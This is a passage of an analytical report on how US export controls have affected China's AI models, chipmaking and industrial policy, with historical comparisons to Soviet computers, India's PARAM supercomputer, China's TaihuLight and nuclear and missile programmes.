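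- Overlapping: chips calculate while they are also exchanging data, which hides much of the delay from the H800's slow connections.

Only the overlapping method answers a specific American restriction. The others would have saved any developer money.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign developers to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to its smaller training compute. These remarks are fairly credible, since a company gains little by advertising its own model's weaknesses.

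The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, of which the one for GPT-5's compute is speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |

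The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after that model's release, with an eighth of the compute. Over the year, DeepSeek's scores rose by 13 points while its training compute rose by only about 27%. Nearly all of its progress must therefore have come from better methods, though DeepSeek did not necessarily invent them.

### Efficiency under scarcity

Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research turned towards saving compute after the 2022 controls, with a growing relative emphasis on compressing models and on running and adapting them with little compute. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made many more copies of open language-model projects to work on, a far larger increase than among American developers. Both findings are associations. ChatGPT appeared weeks after the October 2022 rules and set off a worldwide rush into language models,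 so it is hard to say how much of the change in research the controls caused.

For efficiency to narrow the gap, Chinese developers must also improve it faster than American ones, and the evidence for that is mixed. On tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task with Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times the $0.28 it paid with V4 Pro. But Opus 4.5 was an expensive flagship. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices are also an imperfect guide to compute, because a company can sell at a loss.

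Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute innovate faster overall. Testing an idea at scale takes chips, and the companies with the most compute developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. However, developers short of compute may take risks on unusual designs that a developer with a huge training run would avoid.

### Learning from rivals' methods and outputs

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of catching up by imitation. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and R1 followed four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower many failed experiments, even if the inventor publishes few details. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

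Imitation also has limits. A developer that understood a rival's method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. American companies can copy DeepSeek's published methods just as easily. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could just copy other developers' results.

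A developer can also train a model on answers generated by a rival's model, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no better model to learn from. DeepSeek trained other companies' smaller models on answers from its own R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. About four billion tokens may be enough for such training, and by one estimate MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude.

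Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a developer's compute several times more effective, but less than ten times. That would be enough to account for the two- to threefold advantage that the measured lag seems to imply. However, the estimate relies on a few awkward comparisons, and models trained this way often do better on popular tests than on unfamiliar work.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results may come from distillation. Distillation could have this effect because American companies block many hacking requests, so a model that learned from their outputs would have seen few good examples of hacking. Moonshot may equally have put little effort into cyber skills, and the test results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

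### Chips bought before the controls took effect

High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. DeepSeek could then buy H800s legally until the rules tightened in November 2023. V3 and R1 provide almost no evidence about the effect of the 2023 rules, because DeepSeek trained them on chips obtained before those rules took effect. They do show that the 2022 rules left a large loophole by limiting the speed of the connections between chips but not the chips' arithmetic speed.

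DeepSeek's training compute was nearly flat during 2025, as one would expect from a company relying on a fixed stock of chips. By April 2026, when V4 appeared, a stock that stopped growing in November 2023 would have fallen about ninefold behind one growing 2.5 times a year. If old chips were the main reason China's lag was small, the lag should have grown sharply by then. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, which is at the upper end of the 2026 estimates but far from a collapse. Old chips probably explain much of DeepSeek's success in 2024 and early 2025. By 2026 Chinese developers must have relied more on newer sources of compute, including rented and smuggled chips, and on what they learned from others.

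Domestic chips have helped less with training. DeepSeek, for example, tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

### What a test score leaves out

CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in a commercial cloud, so it measured what the model can do for one customer at a time on hardware that Chinese companies struggle to obtain. A company that serves millions of people needs far more chips. Without them, it has to ration access or limit how long its models reason. This matters more now that people use Chinese models for demanding work. SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can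 do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

Scores also don't measure how many experiments a developer had the compute to run. AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, and a finished model uses only the ideas that worked. A developer that tests fewer ideas may keep up for a while by copying, then fall behind when the leaders stop publishing. This disadvantage could grow if AI systems take over more AI research, because a company with ten times the chips can run many more of those systems. American developers also hold back some of their best models, so the measured lag is shorter than the real one.

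Test scores cannot show whether the lag would have been smaller without export controls. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023, after the first broad controls, so it has no earlier lag to compare with later ones. A steady lag could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they stopped China from narrowing it. According to the formula used above, the seven-month lag would be about three months shorter if free access to Nvidia's chips had doubled Chinese developers' compute. It would be about five months shorter if their compute had tripled, leaving China almost level.

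If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the loss comes from a lack of chips and how much from a lack of access to American models. The November 2026 rule on rented chips looks like the kind of sudden tightening that should make the effect of compute easier to measure, but Ahmed reports that American developers are cracking down on distillation at the same time.

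## Company and government records: how China responded

Company accounts, patent filings and purchasing figures are better evidence than Chinese models' test scores of what companies and officials in China did once American suppliers became unreliable. Economists have used these records to estimate how export controls affect the firms on both sides of a blocked sale.

### Comparing similar firms before and after a control

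Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose firms that lose a foreign supplier to an export control raise their research spending from 100 to 150, while similar firms that keep their suppliers raise theirs from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of the control is 20, the difference between the two increases. This estimate is right only if both groups' spending would have risen by the same amount without the control. Researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but that check can't rule out another event that affected the groups differently just as the control took effect.

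CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* sorts 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries by whether they told investors that a control had affected them. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies spent 68% more on research than in the two years before, and the others spent 27% more. CSIS suggests that the AI boom, rather than lost Chinese sales, probably explains this 41-point gap, because the controls covered products that data centres everywhere wanted. After Washington restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, when there was no such boom, both groups raised their research spending by about 30%. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the controls left these companies short of research money, but it can't isolate the controls' effect.

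A wider group of American suppliers fared worse. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers companies in all industries whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists. The most important is the Entity List, which requires exporters to seek a licence that BIS will usually refuse. In the 20 days after a customer's listing, the supplier's shares lost an average of 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. Listings between 2010 and 2022 reduced the combined market value of the 156 suppliers in the sample by about $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% compared with exporters of similar size in the same industry. They did not replace the lost customers at home or in allied countries within three years.

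The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, ending 50 to 75% more of those relationships than comparable exporters did. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would resell to listed companies or be listed next. An American listing therefore reduces supply to many more companies than it names, and it gives Chinese firms that have broken no rules a reason to look for other suppliers.

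### Chinese firms after a control

The same study found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also sold more, especially those in US-allied countries. However, the number of suppliers doesn't measure their quality, so it doesn't show whether the replacements were as good.

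Three other studies estimate how controls affected Chinese firms' size and research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) and *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) examine the Entity List. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses.

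| Study | Affected firms | Comparison firms | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed firms, 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36%, no significant change in solvency |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed firms, 2006–2021 | Unlisted firms with similar patent records | Fewer patents, and of lower quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of restricted goods, 2000–2013 | Importers of goods that BIS dropped from its draft rule | Research spending +49%, patent applications +41%, sales −3% |

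Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms' revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, though only firms listed before 2020 have a five-year record. These losses are relative to unlisted firms, so a listed firm whose revenue stayed flat while its peers' revenue doubled would count as having lost 50%. On average, listed firms became much smaller than they would otherwise have been, but they did not come closer to bankruptcy.

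Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list had enough years of accounts to be included, and a firm that collapsed soon after its listing could not be among them, so the study may understate the harm. It overstates the harm if listed companies moved business into new subsidiaries, which the accounts would not show. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, who work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, acknowledge both problems.

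Studies of innovation under the Entity List disagree. Cao and colleagues found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of a firm's patents, mainly because the firm lost American co-inventors. Firms that already had many patents lost less. Albertson and colleagues cite several other papers in which listed firms filed more patents and became more research-intensive. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures used. Research intensity is research spending divided by revenue, so a firm that loses 58% of its revenue and keeps its research budget unchanged more than doubles its intensity. Patent counts also differ in what they include. Cao and colleagues leave out utility models, a lesser kind of patent available for modest improvements.

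The 2007 rule allows a cleaner comparison because BIS dropped 18 of the draft's 77 categories of goods after public comments and a review. Liu and colleagues compared importers of the goods BIS kept on the list with importers of the goods it dropped. Imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and imports from the whole world fell by 55%, so other countries did not make up for the lost American supply. The affected importers then filed more patents, both in the restricted technologies and in unrelated ones.

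Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in those technologies by 361%. This was a rise of 0.07 applications per supplier a year from a very low base, from about one application for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The researchers had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, so a firm that entered the business after 2007 because it had invented a substitute counts as a supplier from the start, which would exaggerate the effect.

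BIS also chose the goods non-randomly, keeping those with the greatest military value, and the Chinese government may have been raising its support for the same technologies anyway. When Liu and colleagues used only closely matched firms, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, but the rise in patents still was.

Despite these problems, the patent studies agree that the firms most likely to benefit from a control are those that can supply a substitute for what it denies. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields whose inventions are used in the sanctioned technologies and fell in the fields that build on those technologies. A chip control could likewise help a Chinese toolmaker while harming the AI developers who need the chips.

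### From patents to working products

Patents and research spending are indirect measures of technological progress. A company may hold a patent for a product it cannot manufacture. If it pays engineers to reinvent a part it used to import, its research spending rises but its products get no better. The affected importers of 2007 sold slightly less and owned less capital than the comparison firms while spending more on research, which fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

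A chip factory needs every step to work, so patents on furnaces do not help a plant that lacks a lithography machine. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* mentions reports that former ASML engineers built an EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. That would be a remarkable achievement, but a production machine must also expose more than a hundred wafers an hour, month after month, with very few defects. Repeat orders from chipmakers would be much stronger evidence of capability than a prototype or a patent.

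### Purchases of Chinese chip-making tools

Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market, despite state support since 2014. CSIS estimates that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, while Bernstein puts it at just over a quarter in 2026. By both estimates, the share has more than doubled since 2021. Such estimates can differ in whether they include foreign-owned plants in China, or spare parts and servicing, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact share.

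Progress varies greatly between tools. Chinese firms supply about 40% of the domestic market for machines that etch away material or deposit thin films. One of them, Naura, reportedly provides 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. CSIS thinks the gains probably come from plants that make older types of chip, where China could still buy most foreign tools, so buyers there were not replacing something they had lost. They may have feared a later ban, obeyed official instructions, or found that Chinese machines had become good enough, but market shares can't distinguish between these motives.

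Even as the domestic share rose, many American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing because the whole industry was expanding. They said sales would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been removing American equipment from their production lines. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a South Korean study, reports a 32.5% fall in China's imports of chip-making equipment under the October 2022 rules. The fall was especially large in regions where foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix have plants. Korean exports to China dropped while Dutch exports rose, so companies in one allied country lost sales and those in another gained them.

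CSIS also attributes a 9.8% fall in China's integrated circuit output in 2022 to the controls. The broad rules came only in October of that year, so they can't have caused much of the fall.

### What Beijing decided, and when

Several of the policies that commentators describe as China's response to the controls are older than the controls.

The state's main chip fund, often called the Big Fund, dates from 2014. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in May 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first and the third was 69% larger than the second, so growth sped up after 2022, but the fund was already expanding fast. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion for all public funding of the chip effort since 2014. ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* cites a December 2022 Reuters report that Beijing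 was preparing a further package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion). The Reuters report described a plan and relied on three unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of what the government spent, though spending on that scale would have been a break with earlier policy.

Official targets for self-sufficiency are also older than the controls. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of the chips China used by 2025, but they provided about 30%. The plan's target for chip-making equipment was only 30%, and Chinese toolmakers passed it. Jin and colleagues note that the national five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 both made technological self-reliance a priority. Later documents are more urgent. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in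 chips and several other technologies. In January 2026 Zhejiang province announced that it would design and manufacture chips of 7 to 3 nanometres within five years. These targets are good evidence of intent, but the missed 70% target is a reason not to use them as forecasts.

The Chinese government has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results for most of that time because foreign chips were better. Its demands have since become more specific, and in 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The campaign against Nvidia's AI chips is new, as Beijing had little reason for one before October 2022, when Chinese companies could buy those chips freely and had no comparable domestic product. According to CSIS, after President Trump approved H200 sales, the government encouraged companies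 to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned a cap on imports of advanced AI chips.

Beijing's handling of the H200 also has no precedent before 2022, and it showed that the push to do without American hardware comes mainly from the government. The government rationed the chip while the largest internet companies were rushing to order Nvidia's desktop cards. But officials let some H200s in for training, so they seem to be trying to protect domestic chipmakers without crippling AI developers, rather than pursuing independence regardless of the consequences.

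Controls on raw materials are the only part of China's response aimed at other countries. Rare earths are 17 metals used in powerful magnets, among other things, and China refines most of the world's supply. Beijing used this advantage well before the chip controls, cutting its export quotas in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Liu and colleagues cite research by the economist Laura Alfaro and others, who found that the cuts led to new sources of supply and more innovation in the foreign industries that depended on rare earths. Critics say American chip controls have had the same unintended effect in China.

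Beijing's more recent restrictions often followed American ones closely:

- July 2023: China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips that are not rare earths.
- December 2024: it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory.
- April 2025: it required licences for seven rare earths, in a dispute mainly about American tariffs.
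- October 2025: it claimed control over some foreign-made goods that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. BIS had extended its own restrictions to affiliates of listed companies ten days earlier.

In November 2025 China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule. The October measures seem to have changed American policy, which China's chip funds and purchasing rules had not done. But the truce also covered tariffs, so it is unclear how much of the American concession was due to rare earths.

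### Protected market or higher cost

CSIS argues in its localisation study that the controls may be strengthening China's toolmakers in a way that decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. The government had provided money and set targets since 2014, yet chipmakers kept buying foreign tools. Once chipmakers believed Washington might cut them off, Chinese tools became the safer choice, even when they were worse. Chinese toolmakers gained customers, which gave them the income and factory experience they needed to improve.

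The opposing view is that Beijing would have built this industry anyway and that the controls made doing so slower and more expensive. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* supports this view with the case of solar cells. The United States never restricted solar manufacturing equipment, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Naura is a leading Chinese supplier of equipment for both solar cells and chips. CSIS concludes that the two industries developed differently mainly because chip-making tools are far more complex, and less because one faced controls and the other did not. On this view, listed firms' lost revenue and the research spending on reinventing imported parts are extra costs of the controls.

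The main disagreement is about what Chinese chipmakers would have bought if they had felt sure of their foreign suppliers. The low share of domestic tools up to 2021 favours the view that fear of American rules drove the change, but solar toolmakers also needed years of learning before they took over their market. Comparing different kinds of tool would help. If fear of American rules was the cause, Chinese suppliers should have gained most where American companies used to dominate. Etching and deposition fit that prediction, since Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in both. But these tools are also easier for a newcomer to make than advanced lithography tools, so years of learning could also explain the gains, as in solar.

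The dates are better evidence of the government's motives than of the chipmakers'. American pressure began before October 2022. Washington restricted Huawei in May 2019, and the Big Fund's second round came five months later, so some of what looks like independent Chinese policy may already have been a reaction. The fund and "Made in China 2025" are older than the Huawei restrictions, so those restrictions cannot have created Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency. They more plausibly changed the behaviour of companies, which had resisted official pressure for years and then began to buy Chinese tools even for plants that could still import foreign ones.

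Relaxing the controls would probably not reverse that change. A chipmaker that has spent two years getting a Chinese furnace to work reliably has little reason to return to an American one, because new controls could cut off its supply of spare parts.

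## Historical cases of denied technology: computers, missiles and bombs

Nobody yet knows whether China's substitutes for foreign chip technology will match the originals. Earlier denials of technology are over, so their results are easier to judge. How quickly a country found a substitute depended heavily on what it had when the denial began, and in several well-known cases it had already started work on one.

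### Soviet computers under the Western embargo

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. The government approved some sales. According to Time, the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975 for about $5 million each.

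Soviet engineers had started close to the frontier of computing. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, reports that they got a stored-program digital computer working in 1951, two years after the first such machine in Britain. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into series production.

The Soviet Union then fell behind, largely by choice according to Goodman. Soviet leaders saw computers as tools for scientific calculation and did not think mass production was worth the cost. Between 1960 and 1963, IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers. In about 15 years, Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20, a machine important to the military, and its successor. Goodman thinks the military could have had better machines if it had pressed for them. Moscow also restricted its engineers' travel, which cut them off from knowledge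 that Western embargoes did not cover.

In the mid-1960s IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. By 1970 it had built over 35,000. The Soviet Union's own compatible family, the Ural-10 series, probably never reached 1,000. Moscow announced a new family, called Ryad, in December 1967, and after some argument with its East European allies based it on IBM's design. This let the Soviet bloc use software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars. CoCom could not have kept that software from the bloc, because thousands of IBM's customers around the world had copies and some East European countries had bought System/360 machines legally.

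The hardware was much harder to obtain. Engineers copied how IBM's machines responded to instructions, but had to design and manufacture the parts themselves. The work involved 70 to 80 organisations and several hundred thousand people, and Goodman found that it took as long as IBM's original development. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* reported that the programme was at least three years behind schedule.

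The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that Soviet customers received the first Ryad machines seven to eight years after IBM delivered the equivalent models. The second generation, based on IBM's next family, was just as late. Counting quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the lag. The Soviet Union was four to six years behind in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. It had no supercomputer to match the one the American company Cray first delivered in 1976.

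How much of this lag the embargo caused is disputed. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, judged the controls on the most powerful computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations", because the Soviet bloc rarely acquired and used such machines covertly. The US Commerce Department, which administered the controls, funded their study. A low rate of smuggling also doesn't show how good Soviet computers would have been without the embargo.

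The CIA attributed the lag almost entirely to domestic causes. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and had little reason to take risks. Secrecy led separate teams to repeat each other's work, and officials worried that computers would weaken their control over information.

In one case, no embargo stopped a Japanese company from building a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation. The company handed the factory over in December 1976. The factory was supposed to make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, about 4% of its capacity for that period. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. The Japanese company itself stopped making this kind of memory in 1976.

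Differences within the Soviet bloc also suggest that Moscow's own restrictions mattered. Goodman thought that some East European countries, despite facing the same embargo, might be more capable in computing than the Soviet Union relative to their population, and that their greater contact with Western engineers was probably one reason.

The CoCom embargo probably still added to the lag, especially in manufacturing. The CIA expected that foreign factories or detailed production knowledge could narrow particular gaps, at least temporarily. But the Yerevan factory suggests that the embargo did not cause the whole lag.

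Soviet users found ways to get more out of poor hardware. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, describes how designers combined many slow processors and users developed better algorithms. The Russian authors considered this very successful for high-priority work, though little about these methods had appeared in the West. According to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, Soviet leaders still aimed to equal Western technical, economic and military strength by 2000, even though their information technology was five to ten years or more behind.

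### India's Cray and the PARAM

The United States offered India a weaker supercomputer than the one it had requested, although the usual story is that Washington refused to sell one, so India built its own. India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, and in October 1987 the two governments agreed on the single-processor X-MP/14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India said it needed the computer for monsoon research.

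Around the end of 1987, the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build supercomputers in India. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* gives the centre's first goal as building a machine capable of a billion calculations a second within three years for 300 million rupees. C-DAC roughly met the deadline and began selling its computer, the PARAM, in 1991.

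In a second deal, Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued among themselves for two years about how to prevent its use in designing nuclear weapons and missiles, which delayed the export licence. India withdrew from the deal in December 1992 (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). The PARAM was already on sale by then, so the deal's failure cannot have caused India to build it. The 1987 refusal is a more plausible cause.

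C-DAC managed without Cray's technology by connecting many transputers, microprocessors that a British company designed to work together in large numbers. Geospatial World notes that the American embargo did not cover them because they were British. They would have been hard to control anyway. Goodman, Levin and colleagues report that the manufacturer had made over a million and that a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of such chips.

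Auerbach wrote that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, but far less powerful than the best Crays. He did not say how this was measured, and the comparison favours the PARAM because the Cray used 11-year-old technology. A machine with many processors also reaches its full speed only when programmers can divide the work among them. Still, the PARAM gave India's space agency a satisfactory way to process radar images, and C-DAC sold machines to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany for about $350,000 each. By 1996 it had sold 30, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*.

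Supporters and opponents of export controls in Washington both thought the PARAM proved them right. Cray's director of international trade said the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, said that India's need to develop its own machine vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to get. His claim would be stronger if the PARAM had been too weak for weapons work or had arrived too late for it, but he offered no evidence of either. India's atomic research centre and a defence laboratory also built their own computers.

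The conditions on the sale of the first Cray may have achieved more. Auerbach cites an Indian newspaper report that scientists tried to use it for calculations on combat aircraft and missiles, and were turned away. Supervision thus kept this computer out of military work, although it couldn't stop the scientists from looking for another.

The United States later relaxed its position. In 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute that had failed to get its Cray, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998). Cray also returned to the Indian market that year. C-DAC's director complained that the United States now wanted to stop India from developing a supercomputer industry. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but renewed access to foreign machines does take customers from domestic ones.

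### Chinese supercomputers before and after April 2015

In April 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying advanced processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. Fourteen months later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest computer in the world, which ran entirely on Chinese-designed processors. TOP500 (2016), the group that ranks supercomputers, reported that it performed 93 quadrillion calculations a second (93 petaflops) on the standard test, nearly three times as many as the previous leader, Tianhe-2. That machine, also Chinese but built with Intel processors, had topped the group's previous six lists.

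China had begun developing TaihuLight's processor years before the American ban, although the dates make the ban look like the cause. Feldman (2016) explains in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the same Chinese research centre built another supercomputer, BlueLight, in 2011 with an earlier ShenWei processor, which was already the third generation of its line. The centre then spent five years developing that processor's successor, which was about 22 times as fast. Feldman concludes that the ban probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule, because its designers had already planned to use the new ShenWei chips.

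The ban did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade. Observers had expected new Intel processors to raise its speed to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Its operators instead had to wait for a Chinese accelerator chip, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the rankings only in June 2018, at 61 petaflops. The ban therefore set back a centre that relied on Intel by about two years, but had little or no effect on one that had developed its own processors. Feldman also reports that the ban led to a more concerted Chinese effort to make such chips, so it probably strengthened an existing policy.

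TaihuLight's one serious weakness was its memory, which was slightly smaller than that of Japan's K computer, a machine only about a ninth as fast. The memory was also of an older, slower type, so the processors would often have to wait for data. TaihuLight could still do real scientific work. The supercomputing expert Jack Dongarra, quoted by Feldman, said it was "not just a stunt machine", and two simulation programs ran on it at 30 to 40 petaflops.

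TaihuLight used 40,960 of the new processors. Supplying a whole country would have taken far more, and most other Chinese machines in the rankings still used American processors.

### Two bombs and a missile

Some of the best-known examples of a state overcoming the denial of a technology involve nuclear weapons. British scientists helped to build the first American atomic bombs during the Second World War, but the McMahon Act of August 1946 barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country.

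The British government decided in December 1945 to build a reactor that could make plutonium, so it was already moving towards a bomb when the US McMahon Act cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. The cutoff seems to have hardened its attitude. According to an official who was present, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues in October 1946 that Britain had to have the bomb whatever it cost, partly because the American secretary of state had just talked down to him. Ministers formally approved the weapon in January 1947, and Britain tested it in October 1952, about six years after the act.

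Britain's atomic bomb worked, but the United States tested its first hydrogen device four weeks later, and Britain needed another five years to match that. The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, partly because of British success and partly because of alarm over the Soviet Sputnik satellite.

China lost Soviet help part-way through its nuclear weapons programme. In 1955 Mao Zedong's government decided to build a bomb, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a sample weapon and technical data. Moscow withdrew that promise in June 1959 and recalled its experts in the summer of 1960. It had already provided training, a research reactor and much of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

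In 1961, during a famine, Chinese leaders debated whether the country could afford to continue its nuclear weapons programme. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers, and the programme went ahead. China tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over five years after Moscow broke its promise to help. It code-named the device 596, after the date of the Soviet refusal, June 1959. The refusal had become a source of pride, but China had wanted the bomb before the Soviet Union offered any help.

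Argentina began developing the Condor II missile in the 1980s with money from Egypt and Iraq and expertise from European companies. It was meant to carry a warhead about 1,000 kilometres. In 1987 the United States and six other industrial countries agreed to restrict exports of missile technology through the Missile Technology Control Regime. In 1988 American investigators broke up an Egyptian scheme to smuggle missile materials out of the United States.

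President Carlos Menem cancelled Argentina's Condor missile in 1991, before a complete one had flown. Export restrictions had made the project harder, but Argentina was also recovering from hyperinflation, its foreign partners had dropped out, and Menem wanted better relations with Washington. The case is therefore weak evidence that denial alone can stop a determined state. Argentina joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1993. The outcome fits Drezner's theory, since a government that expected few future disputes with the United States had little to lose by conceding and something to gain.

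### What separates fast substitution from lasting lag

| Technology denied | What the target already had | Time to a substitute | Quality of the substitute | What the leaders decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western computers, to the Soviet bloc | Its own computers since 1951 | 7–8 years behind each IBM family | Ran IBM software, but less reliable and in short supply | Copy IBM instead of relying on Soviet designs |
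| Cray X-MP/24, to India | Skilled engineers and a weaker Cray on offer | About 3 years | Cheap and useful, well below the best Crays | Fund a domestic machine |
| Intel processors, to Chinese centres | Three generations of ShenWei chips | None needed for TaihuLight, about 2 years' delay for Tianhe-2 | World's fastest on the standard test, short of memory | Increase support for domestic chips |
| American bomb data, to Britain | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | 6 years | Comparable to the American bombs of 1945 | Build a bomb at almost any cost |
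| Soviet bomb data, to China | Soviet training and enrichment equipment | 5 years | Working uranium bomb | Continue despite famine |
| Missile technology, to Argentina | Foreign money and hired expertise | Never | No complete missile flown | Cancel |

An atomic bomb of 1945 quality could still destroy a city in 1952, so Britain got most of what it wanted by matching an old American design. Computers, however, kept improving. By the time the Soviet bloc had copied one family of IBM computers, IBM was selling a newer one. Copying cannot start until the original exists, so a country that always takes seven years to copy a computer will always be at least seven years behind.

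The same lag is worse in a faster-moving field. If performance doubles every three years, a copy that arrives seven years late has about a fifth of the latest product's performance. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, as it has for Nvidia's best chips, the copy has about a thirtieth.

Quantity matters as much. A government can give a single project its best engineers, pay a high price for each part and throw away any that fail. The Soviet Union was good at such projects. A US intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's in general, but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

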